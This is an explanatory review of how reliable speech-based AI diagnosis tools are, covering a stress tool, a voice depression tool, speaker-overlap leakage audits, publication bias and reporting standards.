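A person's word choice is moderately stable from one picture description to another. *Lexical Speech Features of Spontaneous Speech in Older Persons* compared 16 measures of vocabulary and word use across three descriptions by each participant. The average correlation between descriptions was 0.66 in people with mild cognitive impairment and 0.64 in people without it. At a correlation of 0.65, a measure taken from one description accounts for about 42% of the variation in the same measure taken from another.

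A feature is useful for diagnosis only if it is stable within a person and also changes with the disease. Pitch is stable largely because people have different voices, and those differences also let a classifier recognise a speaker.

Unstable features lower accuracy in the study as well as in the clinic, so they don't directly inflate the reported accuracy. But they give a small study more chances to find an accidental pattern, because they behave partly like the random numbers in the feature-selection example. And if each speaker came only once, all the segments from that visit are affected by the same cold or bad night, so the team can't tell a stable difference between people from a difference between days.

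Averaging several recordings of the same person helps. The ICC for an average of k recordings is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

so a feature with an ICC of 0.5 reaches 0.67 with two recordings and 0.80 with four. A clinic that asked patients to record themselves four times in a week could use features that a single visit would make unreliable.

### An independent test of a stress tool

Cigna, a large American health insurer, offered a free online tool that asked people to talk for at least a minute and then rated their stress from the sound of their speech and the words they used. Cigna advertised the tool as "clinical grade". Yawer, Liss and Berisha found no published data to support that claim, so they tested the tool themselves in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress* (2023).

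Researchers asked 60 adults at Arizona State University to use the tool twice in one session of ten minutes or less. Everyone used the same headset in the same quiet room, and nobody saw a score between the two uses. Participants also filled in the Perceived Stress Scale, an established ten-question questionnaire. A person's stress should hardly change in ten minutes, so the tool's two scores ought to agree.

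The first and second scores did not agree, with an ICC of −0.106. With 60 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.15, far below the 0.5 that Yawer and colleagues had set in advance as acceptable for a new test. The average of a person's two scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.20, which is not statistically significant. The best combination of both scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in the questionnaire.

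Users choose one of eight questions to answer, and all but one of the participants chose a different question the second time, so some of the disagreement between their two scores may come from the change of topic. The disagreement is still a problem for the tool, because Cigna offered the choice of questions and encouraged people to retake the test. The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of 26, and the correlation with the questionnaire might be higher in a group with a wider range of stress. A wider range would affect the main finding much less, because scores with an ICC near zero can hardly correlate with anything.

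Liss and Berisha own shares in Aural Analytics, another speech-analysis company, so they had a commercial interest in the subject. But the experiment is simple enough for anyone to repeat, and the result is clear.

Yawer and colleagues, citing Stegmann and colleagues, argue that the variability of speech limits how accurately complex conditions can be diagnosed from it, however much training data is used. This is true for a single short recording, but averaging recordings from several days raises the limit if the score is at least somewhat stable.

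### A depression tool tested on thousands of people

Kintsugi, a company in California, developed a tool to detect depression from the sound of a person's voice, without using the words. The company's evaluation, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025, *Annals of Family Medicine*), is much larger than most studies in this field. The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants answered "How was your day?" on their own devices for at least 25 seconds and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression.

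The analysis included 14,898 of the 85,530 people who enrolled. The team excluded 64,058 who failed at least one eligibility condition. The reasons included incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent entries, as might be expected in a paid online survey. The team excluded another 6,574, or 31% of those otherwise eligible, because their audio was unusable. A clinic that relies on patients' own phones might have to ask many of them to record again.

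The *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025) describe a four-layer neural network, which the team trained on 10,442 people and tested on the other 4,456. The team first reduced each recording to 1,024 numbers. Each person appears only once in the data, so no speaker is in both the training and test sets. Depressed and healthy participants responded to the same advertisements and recorded themselves in the same way. This avoids a flaw in many smaller corpora, where one group was recorded in a hospital and the other in an office.

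Sensitivity was 71.3% (95% interval 69.0 to 73.5) and specificity 73.5% (71.5 to 75.5). With so many test speakers, results this far above guessing can't be due to luck, so the voices contain information about how people answered the questionnaire. But the accuracy is well below 90%, even with a training set a hundred times the size of most corpora.

These percentages also exclude 920 people, or 21% of the test group, for whom the tool gave no result because their scores fell between two thresholds. Kintsugi's documentation for a later release confirms that undecided cases count neither for nor against the model. Withholding a result can be sensible, since a clinician can assess the uncertain cases. But excluding those cases raises the percentages, because they are the ones a program is most likely to get wrong.

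The published percentages imply that the tool gave a correct answer for roughly 2,560 of the 4,456 people (58%), a wrong answer for about 970 (22%) and no answer for the rest. Tossing a coin for the undecided cases would have made the overall accuracy about 68%. The article describes only two sets of data, so the team may have chosen the thresholds on the same people it then tested. With just two thresholds and thousands of people, that would have raised the figures very little.

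The tool treated men and women differently:

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 71.5% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 71.6% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 75.1% |

The model missed 41% of the men with high questionnaire scores, compared with 26% of the women. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it had too few men to learn from, because men made up 27% of the training set. But balanced accuracy is the same for both sexes, so the model distinguishes depressed people from others equally well among men and women. It seems to give men lower scores across the board, whereas the microphone in the earlier example raised scores. Mazur and colleagues mention research suggesting that a program can learn to associate a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression, which would produce this pattern.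 A separate threshold for men could even out the sensitivity.

Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it. The US National Science Foundation paid for the research, but the company controlled the decision to publish and the data, some of which are proprietary. Kintsugi had reasons to report a higher figure than 71%, which makes the modest result more believable.

The test was still internal, because the test speakers were recruited through the same advertisements and answered the same question as the training speakers. None of them were patients in a doctor's surgery. The reference was the PHQ-9 questionnaire rather than a diagnosis. According to Mazur and colleagues, the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for depression, so a tool that agreed with it perfectly would still misjudge about one person in eight.

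Kintsugi later ran a trial against a stricter reference, the SCID-5, a structured interview that clinicians use to diagnose mental disorders. The trial's registration, as listed by Syfrah (2025), set a target of at least 70% for the lower bounds of both sensitivity and specificity, again counting only people for whom the device gave a result. If "lower bound" means the lower end of the confidence interval, the sensitivity in the 2025 article would have just missed this target, because its interval started at 69.0%.

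The product is no longer on sale. According to AI Directory, Kintsugi announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business because it could not get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in time. Accounts differ on how far the application got. In slides prepared for the FDA, Kintsugi described the trial as part of its submission under De Novo, the agency's route for new kinds of device. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises on such submissions, says that Kintsugi spent four years in discussions and $16 million on regulatory work but never filed an application.

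Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, blamed the closure on timing, luck and a distressed market, and released the company's core work to the public (Chang, in *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*). The announcement does not give the result of the trial, so the public does not know whether the tool succeeded against clinicians' diagnoses, and the closure is not evidence that it failed. Outsiders can test the released models on their own recordings, which is impossible with most commercial tools.

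### Clear cases and people with complaints

Most of the 69 studies in the Parkinson's review compared diagnosed patients with healthy people. In the Alzheimer's review, 12 of the 14 studies of speech and text only separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, and none separated Alzheimer's disease from another illness.

Doctors rarely have to tell people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, because people without complaints don't ask for a test. The people who do come may have a tremor from another cause, a voice roughened by smoking or reflux, or slow speech from depression. Those who have Parkinson's are often in its early stages, with milder symptoms than the patients in a research corpus.

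In the earlier example, the classifier's scores average 0 for healthy controls and 2 for established patients. If early patients in the clinic average 1.2 and people with other complaints average 0.6, then with the threshold still at 1, sensitivity falls from 84% to 58%, specificity from 84% to 66%, and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.66. These drops come entirely from the change in who is tested, without any fault in the microphone, the split or the program. The numbers are invented, and the real loss depends on the disease and on who gets referred, but accuracy falls both when patients are at an earlier stage and when the comparison group has other complaints.

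Mazur and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity are generally stable when a disease becomes rarer or more common. This is true if only the proportion of patients changes, but not if the patients also have milder disease or the people without the disease have another condition.

The Kintsugi study is less exposed to this problem than most. Its participants' scores covered the whole range of the questionnaire, with a median of 9, one point below the cut-off. Many were therefore borderline cases, which are harder to classify than severely depressed patients and volunteers without symptoms. Its figures of 71% and 73% are not directly comparable with a figure of 95% from a study of clear cases, and they are probably a better guide to what a doctor could expect.

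### What a positive result means

Patients want to know how likely they are to be ill if the program says so. That is the program's precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

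Many corpora contain about as many patients as controls, which corresponds to a prevalence of 50%. In ordinary practice, most conditions are much rarer. For a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%:

| Prevalence | Chance that a positive result is right | Chance that a negative result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 59% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 99.8% |

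About 1% of people over 60 have Parkinson's disease, according to the Parkinson's review. If 1,000 people over 60 took the test, it would identify eight or nine of the ten patients and wrongly flag about 149 healthy people. For half of the positive results to be right, specificity would have to be 99.1% instead of 85%. To measure a specificity that high, a study needs hundreds of controls, but most corpora have fewer than a hundred. The high values in the last column are mostly due to the low prevalence, because a negative result would be right 99% of the time even if the program ignored the recording and labeled everyone healthy.

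Just over 45% of the people in the Kintsugi study had high questionnaire scores, which is why 69% of its positive results were right. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States as 8.6%. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 20% of positive results would be right.

A screening test can be worthwhile even if most of its positive results are false, as long as the next step is cheap and harmless. Mazur and colleagues propose the tool as an aid to doctors, not as a diagnosis, and estimate that only 4% of primary care patients in the United States are screened for depression. Among 1,000 adults, of whom 86 are depressed, the tool would flag about 61 of those who are depressed and 242 who are not.

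At the 88% figure, the PHQ-9 would flag about 76 of the 86, along with 110 others. This comparison favours the voice tool because it leaves out the fifth of people who get no verdict and treats agreement with the questionnaire as agreement with a diagnosis. The questionnaire still does much better, and it has only nine questions. In the COVID-19 audio study, too, asking people about their symptoms worked as well as analysing recordings of them. A voice test for depression therefore makes most sense where people would not fill in a questionnaire or answer it honestly, but Mazur and colleagues did not test it in those situations.

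## How common the errors are, and why small studies report higher accuracy

Speaker overlap, tuning on the test data and recording confounds can each inflate a study's reported accuracy. To find out how many published studies have these errors, reviewers have to read each paper, and many research teams do not report how they divided their data. This omission is poor reporting, but the study itself may be sound. Reviewers should therefore count papers in which speakers demonstrably overlapped separately from those in which overlap merely cannot be ruled out.

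Leakage is also a problem in machine learning research outside speech. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of wearable sensors and phones and found that 28 had split their data by record.

### Audits of how studies divide their data

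*Voice disorders classification using machine learning* (Gupta, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 articles, published between 2013 and May 2025, on programs that tell several voice disorders apart instead of just separating patients from controls. Of these, 52 used cross-validation, 25 set aside part of the data for testing, and three did not explain how they tested their programs. Most did not make clear how they had separated training and test data, and the review cites only three that explicitly kept the same speaker from appearing in both.

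For as many as 77 articles, it is unclear whether the same speakers appeared in both the training and test sets. The most common task was holding the vowel "a", and a team that used only one such recording per person could not have put the same speaker in both sets. The review does not count how many articles used several recordings per person.

The test sets were also small, averaging about 118 samples. More than half of the articles had at least four classes, which leaves 30 or fewer samples per class in a test set of average size. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 25 samples has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, even if every sample comes from a different person. The standard deviation of test-set size was larger than the average, so a few big test sets probably pulled the average up and most articles had fewer than 118 test samples. Only one of the 80 articles tested its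 classifier on a different database.

*Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* sorted its 69 studies by method of validation. It found that 28 used k-fold cross-validation, 25 used a fixed split, nine used external or federated validation, eight left out one subject or one sample at a time, and three used nested cross-validation. Federated methods train across several sites without pooling the recordings. The categories add up to more than 69, so some studies were counted more than once.

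The review does not report how many of the k-fold studies kept each speaker's recordings together, so we can't tell from these counts how many studies had speaker overlap. It describes the eight leave-one-out studies as subject-independent, but leaving out one sample prevents overlap only if each person supplied a single sample. In the Oxford data, where each person supplied six or seven recordings, leaving out one recording at a time gave an accuracy 11 points higher than leaving out one person at a time.

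The reviewers could not obtain 99 of the 217 full texts they sought, and they excluded papers that gave too little detail about methods or data. The share of unclear papers is therefore probably higher in the literature than in their sample. Among the included studies, the median of the best reported accuracies was above 90% for every type of model. One of the three studies with nested cross-validation, which covered six datasets in several languages, had a mean F1 of 85% on multilingual tasks and 79% on cross-lingual tests.

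### Twenty-five studies of depression

Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Detection*, looked for leakage in the 25 studies from an earlier systematic review of deep learning for depression, checking each paper and any released code. They chose that review because it had selected for better-quality studies with more transparent reporting. Twenty of the 25 studies used the DAIC-WOZ corpus, so a peculiarity of that corpus could affect most of the results.

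They report that 12 of the 25 studies, or 48%, "suffered from data leakage or were at high risk of leakage". Their reasons for the 12 vary in strength:

| Reason given | Studies |
|---|---|
| The same speakers, or the same data, were in both the training set and the validation or test set | 8 |
| The team cut recordings into 15-second segments and "likely" distributed them across sets | 1 |
| Training and validation error followed suspiciously similar curves | 2 |
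| The "entire paper focuses on identifying speakers" | 1 |

Only the first row is evidence of overlap. Similar error curves are suspicious because a model normally does worse on validation speakers than on training speakers, but they could have other causes. The last reason is weaker still. Judging by its title, that paper tries to separate speaker identity from signs of depression so that a classifier doesn't rely on identity.

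The firm count is therefore eight of 25, or 32%, with a Wilson interval of 17% to 52%. One of these eight studies mixed speakers in only one of its two settings, and another in only one of its two corpora, so the overlap does not affect all of their results. However, "no evidence" of leakage in the remaining 13 may just mean that the papers were vague. In one of the eight, Sha and colleagues found the overlap in the team's code, which most readers would never check.

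The audits together give this picture of speaker overlap:

| Audit | Studies | Overlap shown | Speakers explicitly kept apart | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice disorders | 80 | Not counted | 3 cited | Most of the rest |
| Parkinson's disease | 69 | Not counted | At most 8 by leaving out one at a time; others not counted | Not counted |
| Depression | 25 | 8 | Not counted | 4 suspected, 13 with no sign of it |

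The eight studies with overlap reported a median accuracy of 82%, compared with 83% for the 13 without any sign of it, although the first figure should be higher if overlap inflates accuracy. Overlap was more common among the studies with the highest accuracies. Of the five studies, out of 25, that reported an accuracy above 90%, three had demonstrable overlap, a fourth was under suspicion, and one had no sign of it. With so few studies, this pattern could be due to chance, and reviewers may also look harder for mistakes in a paper that reports 97%. But the pattern fits the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, in which overlap raised the accuracy of some models enormously and that of others only a little.

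Sha and colleagues ran an experiment of their own on Bridge2AI-Voice, which had grown to 833 participants by its third release. They cut each recording of a short reading passage in half and reduced each half to 60 averages describing its frequencies. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on first halves and then had to label second halves, which came either from other people or from a group that included the training speakers. They averaged the results over 50 runs:

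| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different speakers | 65% | 42% | 68% | 55% |
| Shared speakers | 67% | 60% | 68% | 64% |

Overlap inflated sensitivity by 18 points but accuracy by only two, because just 13% of the participants were depressed. The effect was much smaller than the 28 to 39 points that Yeh and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. One likely reason is that each test clip had only one counterpart from the same speaker in the training data, compared with about 19 in the earlier experiment. Everyone also read the same words, so a model could not recognise speakers by their vocabulary.

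The accuracy of single runs ranged from 50% to 76% depending on the random seed, which also determined the data split. Only one of the 25 studies had reported results over several seeds.

Sha and colleagues tested four kinds of model on the Bridge2AI data, with no speaker in both the training and test sets, and balanced accuracy for depression was between 50% and 54%. This test is too limited to support their conclusion that there is no reliable evidence that mental disorders can be detected from audio. Three of the models used only 11 measurements, the fourth used recordings of people reading aloud, and the researchers didn't tune any settings. The participants were patients at specialist clinics, many with voice or neurological disorders, so those without depression often had something else that affected their speech. In the much larger Kintsugi study, sensitivity and specificity were both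 above 70% on speakers absent from the training data, although the tool withheld a result from a fifth of them.

### Recent papers that split by recording and say so

Some researchers were still splitting data by recording in 2026, and sometimes they stated this clearly. In *Use of machine learning and voice for multiclass classification of Parkinson’s disease*, Idrisoglu and Behrens (2026) trained a program to tell from a held vowel whether a speaker had Parkinson's disease, had the lung disease COPD or was healthy. They used 1,723 recordings from 96 people. They set aside 24 people for the final test and randomly divided the other 72 people's recordings between training and validation, noting that some participants were in both.

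Accuracy was 98.1% on the training recordings, 97.6% on the validation recordings and 84.2% on the 24 new people. The program did almost as well on the validation recordings as on the training recordings, as one would expect if it was recognising speakers. Some of the 13-point drop between the validation recordings and the new people could have other causes, since 24 people is a small test group and may have included more difficult cases. Idrisoglu and Behrens give 84.2% as their headline figure, but a team that had not tested the program on new people could have published 97.6%.

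Even the 84.2% may be somewhat too high. All the patients with Parkinson's disease came from the American mPower study and all those with COPD from a Swedish dataset, so the program could have told the two diseases apart by recognising which dataset a recording came from. In the test, it never mistook a Parkinson's recording for COPD. But each dataset also had healthy controls, so this would not have been enough to separate patients from healthy people.

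*Application of machine learning techniques to automate speech mispronunciation detection in children* (Ameli, Nik Ravesh and colleagues, 2026) used a recording-level split for its final test. Ameli and colleagues state that the same child could have recordings in different sets. In the study, 100 children and adolescents said 18 words each, and speech-language pathologists marked every word as correct or mispronounced. The classifier correctly classified 90.9% of the 253 test recordings.

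Overlap matters less here than in a study of Parkinson's disease, because each label applies to a word rather than a child. The program could still benefit from learning that a child mispronounces many words, or how that child normally sounds, so 90.9% is probably too high for children whose speech it was not trained on. Measuring the difference would require a speaker-independent test. Ameli and colleagues described the split, so readers can at least see that overlap may have raised the figure.

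### Risk of bias in 96 studies

*AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* (2025), a meta-analysis in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, covered 20 diseases and included 96 studies, 50 of which had fewer than 100 participants. Its reviewers rated the studies with two standard checklists, QUADAS-2 for diagnosis and QUAPAS for prognosis. Most studies had a high risk of bias in patient selection and in the index test (the test under evaluation, here the speech program).

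A high risk of bias means that a study's design or reporting leaves room for a distorted result. Under QUADAS-2, for example, a study can be rated high-risk for patient selection because it compared diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers, and for the index test because it did not set its threshold in advance. Neither rating shows that the reported accuracy is wrong. The checklists also miss some errors. Sha and colleagues point out that methods for assessing evidence often predate machine learning and overlook leakage. These ratings therefore can't be added to the counts of speaker overlap.

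The meta-analysis pooled the results for three groups of diseases:

| Diseases | Studies | Participants | Average per study | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 11 | 2,577 | 234 | 80% | 77% |
| Cognitive | 27 | 2,068 | 77 | 85% | 83% |
| Movement | 20 | 852 | 43 | 81% | 83% |

These averages are well below the figures above 90% that attract attention, but they are still not estimates of the accuracy a clinic would get. Pooling studies reduces random error but not any bias they share, so if most of the 27 cognitive studies overstate accuracy, their average does too.

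### Reported accuracy falls as studies get larger

Reading a single paper cannot reveal errors that its team did not mention, such as trying 30 analyses and reporting only one. *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2022) therefore looked for signs of such errors across the literature. As the number of participants increases, accuracy should stay level or rise if the studies are sound, but fall if luck and leakage inflate the results.

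They combined three systematic reviews of dementia research, covering papers from 2000 to 2020, and found 77 separate studies that used speech to tell people with cognitive impairment from healthy controls. From these they obtained 59 classifiers with a known accuracy and sample size. The sample size is everyone in the study, including the people in the training set. They then fitted a line to the results:

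accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(n) − 0.09 (if the impairment is not Alzheimer's disease).

The last term covers conditions such as mild cognitive impairment, which are harder to detect. The article does not state the base of the logarithm, but its other figures reveal it. In a regression like this, dividing the standard error of the first number by that of the second gives roughly the typical value of log(n), which here is about 4. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a study of about 60 people. With base 10 it would be 10,000 people, far more than in any of the studies. The logarithm must therefore be natural, and the line predicts these accuracies:

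| People in the study | Alzheimer's disease | Other cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 81% |
| 50 | 86% | 77% |
| 100 | 84% | 75% |
| 500 | 77% | 68% |

A tenfold increase in study size, from 50 people to 500, is associated with a fall of about 9 points in reported accuracy (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 14 points). The published p-value of below 0.0001 does not match the published t-statistic of −3.61, which gives about 0.0007 with 59 results. The mistake makes no practical difference, because a slope this steep would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

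The interval is too narrow, because many of the 59 classifiers probably used the Pitt recordings and so relied on speech from some of the same people.

When a study reported several models, Berisha and colleagues used the one with the best average performance, which also steepens the line. The best score among several models is partly luck, and luck has a larger effect in a small study. If five equally good models with a true accuracy of 80% had independent errors, the best would score about 7 points too high on average with 50 people and 2 points too high with 500. The real effect is smaller, because models in one study share their test speakers, but it could account for part of the 9-point fall. The rule is still reasonable here, because the best model is usually the one that a paper reports in its abstract and other people quote.

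Berisha and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200 brain-scan studies in which reported accuracy also fell as sample size grew, for schizophrenia, depression, Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They propose that overfitting and publication bias cause the decline.

### How selective publication raises the average

Publication bias can inflate reported accuracies even if every team tests its classifier properly. Suppose 20 teams each develop a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% and test it on 40 new speakers. Their results will scatter around 75% with a standard deviation of 7 points, and the best of the 20 will be about 87% on average. If only that team publishes, readers will overestimate the method's accuracy by about 12 points. If each team had tested on 400 speakers, the best result would be about 79%.

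Real selection is less extreme, but a milder rule has a similar effect. Suppose teams publish whenever they reach 80%:

| Test speakers per team | Share of teams that publish | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 83% |
| 400 | About 1% | 81% |

The difference in the middle column is more important. Small studies can easily reach the threshold by luck, so many would be published with accuracies above 80%, while hardly any large studies would be published. In practice, journals often accept a large study with a lower accuracy because it took more work and its result is more certain. This would make published accuracies fall even more steeply with sample size than they do in the table.

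Researchers have reasons to select this way. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) says papers on new methods get published for their novelty and "state-of-the-art" results, which encourages researchers to aim for a higher score instead of a better answer to a clinical question. It also cites a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets that found no significant differences between the best methods. If the best methods are about equally good, a new record on a small corpus may be mostly due to luck.

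There is little direct evidence of how strong this selection is in speech research. Measuring it would require counting the teams that tested a classifier and then abandoned the paper, and none of these audits counted unpublished work.

### An attempt to undo the selection

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to estimate what the accuracies would have been without overfitting or publication bias. They begin with the accuracy that a team gets from a study of n people, before deciding whether to publish it:

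y = A + αn^β + w.

The first two terms form the learning curve, which describes how a sound classifier improves with more data. A is the limit that accuracy approaches in a very large study. Both α and β are negative, so the second term lowers accuracy when there is little data, and its effect shrinks as n grows.

The last term, w, is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of ζ/√n and a standard deviation of c/√n. The mean represents overfitting, assuming that repeated use of the same test data inflates accuracy in proportion to 1/√n. The standard deviation represents how much accuracy varies by chance with who is in the study. In the model, a team publishes only if y reaches a threshold, which Saidi and colleagues assume is lower for larger studies.

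An example with the values from one of their simulations shows how this can turn a rising curve into a falling one. The values are A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50. Suppose the threshold is 80% for a study of 40 people and 75% for one of 400:

| | 40 people | 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Added by overfitting | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by selective publication | 7.9 points | 0.3 points |
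| Average published accuracy | 85.5% | 79.2% |

In this example, the classifiers' true accuracy rises by about 6 points with the larger sample, but the published accuracies fall by about 6. A reader who believed the published figure from the small studies would overestimate their classifiers' true accuracy by 15 points.

Saidi and colleagues estimate the full distribution of accuracies from the published ones using truncated regression, a method for data from which every value below some limit is missing. They assume that the published accuracies are the upper part of a bell curve, whereas an ordinary regression would assume that they are a fair sample. They then fit the bell curve whose upper part best matches the published results. The fit uses the spread of the results as well as their average, because cutting off the lower part of a bell curve makes the remaining values less spread out.

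They first tested the method on artificial results for which they knew the answer. In one simulation, 20 teams chose features using all their data, trained on 70% of it, tested on the other 30% and reported only accuracies above a threshold. From the reported accuracies alone, the method recovered a learning curve close to the true one. They then applied it to published studies, including the dementia research that Berisha and colleagues had collected, and estimated the ceiling A for each field:

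| Task | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Accuracy of a later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, speech | 79% (75–83) | None given |
| Other cognitive impairment, speech | 76% (71–86) | None given |
| Alzheimer's disease, brain scans | 88% (84–96) | 91%, from 85,721 samples |
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 73% (70–81) | 80%, from 1,100 |
| Autism, brain scans | 87% (80–93) | 75%, from 1,026 |

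These figures are from the 2024 preprint and its supplement. The journal *Patterns* published the paper by Saidi and colleagues in April 2025.

The estimate of 79% for Alzheimer's disease is close to what the straight line from the 2022 study predicts for a study of about 300 people. It also agrees with the 73% to 79% that audio-only systems reached on ADReSS and ADReSSo. But nobody has checked it against a large study of speech. In the three checks on brain scans, two estimates were close and the third was off by 12 points. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism classifier could still improve, although the estimated ceiling may be too high.

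### How far to trust the estimated ceilings

The estimates depend on several assumptions. Saidi and colleagues use the lowest published accuracy among studies of similar size as the publication threshold. Every set of results has a lowest value, so the method finds a threshold even in a field where teams publish everything. In such a field, the correction would be close to zero if there were many studies of each size, because the lowest accuracy would be far below the average. If there were only two or three, the lowest would be near the average, and the method would correct for selection that had not happened. This mainly affects the small-study end of the curve, because chance affects accuracy less in large studies.

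A more serious problem is the assumption that all inflation disappears as studies grow. The assumption is reasonable for inflation caused by luck or by choosing features on the test data, but a recording confound can be just as strong with 1,000 people as with 50. In the original Pitt recordings, a model identified Alzheimer's disease from silence with 98.9% accuracy, and collecting more participants in the same way would not have lowered that figure. Speaker overlap can also occur in large datasets if each person supplies many recordings. If such errors are common among the larger dementia studies, the true ceiling is below 79%.

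The ceiling could be too low for today's methods, because the speech studies date from 2020 or earlier. It also describes the average model in the field, not a biological limit on what speech can reveal, so a better model could exceed it. Language models that classify transcripts have since scored above 80% on ADReSS, though these results also have problems, including the repeated use of the same small test set.

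### Whether larger studies simply have harder patients

Accuracy would also fall as sample size increased if the classification task were harder in larger studies. A team that needs only 40 people can choose patients with obvious symptoms, match the controls carefully and record everyone in one quiet room. A team that needs 500 may have to use several hospitals and accept milder cases, people with other illnesses and recordings from different microphones. Accuracies of 86% in the small study and 77% in the large one could then both be correct, because the group in the large study was more varied.

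Berisha and colleagues can't rule this out, because their analysis separates Alzheimer's disease from other impairments but does not adjust for severity, recording conditions or the number of sites. The size of the effect is plausible too, since a modest change in how ill the patients are can lower accuracy by 9 points. Saidi and colleagues can't rule it out either. They restrict α in their model to values between −2 and −0.5, so the underlying learning curve has to rise, and they will attribute any fall to overfitting or selection whatever its real cause.

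Experiments that hold the difficulty constant are better evidence. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues, using voice recordings, and Flint and colleagues, using brain scans, each drew their large and small samples from a single pool of people, so the larger samples were no harder to classify. Inflated accuracies still appeared mainly in the small samples. Overfitting and luck can therefore make reported accuracy fall as samples grow, without any change in the patients. These experiments do not show how much each cause contributes to the fall in accuracy across published dementia studies.

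The spread of published results can also help distinguish selective publication from easier patients in small studies. If the true accuracy is 75%, about 18% of tests on 40 people should score below 70%. If most of those low scores went unpublished, the published results would bunch up just above 70%. If small studies instead had patients who were easier to diagnose, their results would be higher overall but would still scatter evenly in both directions. Berisha and colleagues found no significant departure from a bell curve in the scatter around their line (p = 0.36), which gives no support to strong selection. But with 59 results from studies of very different sizes, the test could easily miss moderate selection.

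A more decisive test would be to repeat small published studies with new speakers, using the same tasks, the same equipment and patients who are just as ill. If the small studies reported higher accuracy because their patients were easier to diagnose, the new accuracies should be similar. If luck or leakage inflated the original accuracies, the new ones should be lower, and the difference would measure the inflation.

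## Reporting standards and what they would fix

Repeating the small studies with new speakers would take years. Until someone does, readers have to judge each accuracy from the paper that reports it, and many papers omit basic facts such as whether any speaker was in both the training and test sets. Reporting standards are checklists of the facts every paper should include, and some journals require researchers to submit a completed one with the paper.

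### What the general standards require

Four recent standards cover most studies of speech-based diagnosis, though none was written for speech. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what a paper should contain if it develops or tests a model that predicts a diagnosis or a patient's future health. The checklist has 27 items, some with several parts. Its developers chose them through two surveys, the larger with 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting.

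*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains 16 questions for judging how a team built its model and 18 for judging how it tested the model. The two sets are separate because a team can build a model carefully and still test it badly. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for any science that uses a model's performance as evidence for a claim.

The table lists the most relevant items. Item numbers follow the September 2023 version of REFORMS and the part of PROBAST+AI on testing.

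| | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | 12a: how the team used and divided its data. 21: participants and outcomes in each analysis | 4.5: evidence that the split avoided leakage | 5c: details of the split or folds. 6b: how the team handled related samples, such as several from one patient |
| Sample size | 10: how the team arrived at it and why it was sufficient, separately for development and testing | 4.2: evidence that it was reasonable | 3e: sample size and number of cases |
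| Tuning | 12c: all steps in building the model, including tuning | 4.6: whether cross-validation repeated every one of those steps | 5e: details of tuning. 6a: why preparation and modelling used only training data |
| External testing | 16: differences between the development and test data | No question requires it. 4.1: whether the team tested on more than its training data | 8a: evidence of external validity |

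None of the three sets a minimum number of participants. TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI also allow a team to test its model only on its own corpus, as long as the paper makes this clear and the test is sound.

The fourth standard is for studies that compare an AI test with an accepted diagnosis, as most papers on speech do. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends an older checklist called STARD. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental radiologists, the additions cover the source of the data, how experts labelled them, how the team prepared them and developed the algorithm, external evaluation, and fairness.

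*QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026) describes a revision of QUADAS-2, a tool for judging bias in diagnostic studies, in which reviewers rate each accuracy estimate instead of the whole study. This suits speech research, where one paper may contain both a sound estimate and a biased one. Idrisoglu and Behrens, for example, reported 97.6% on recordings from speakers who were also in the training data and 84.2% on new speakers.

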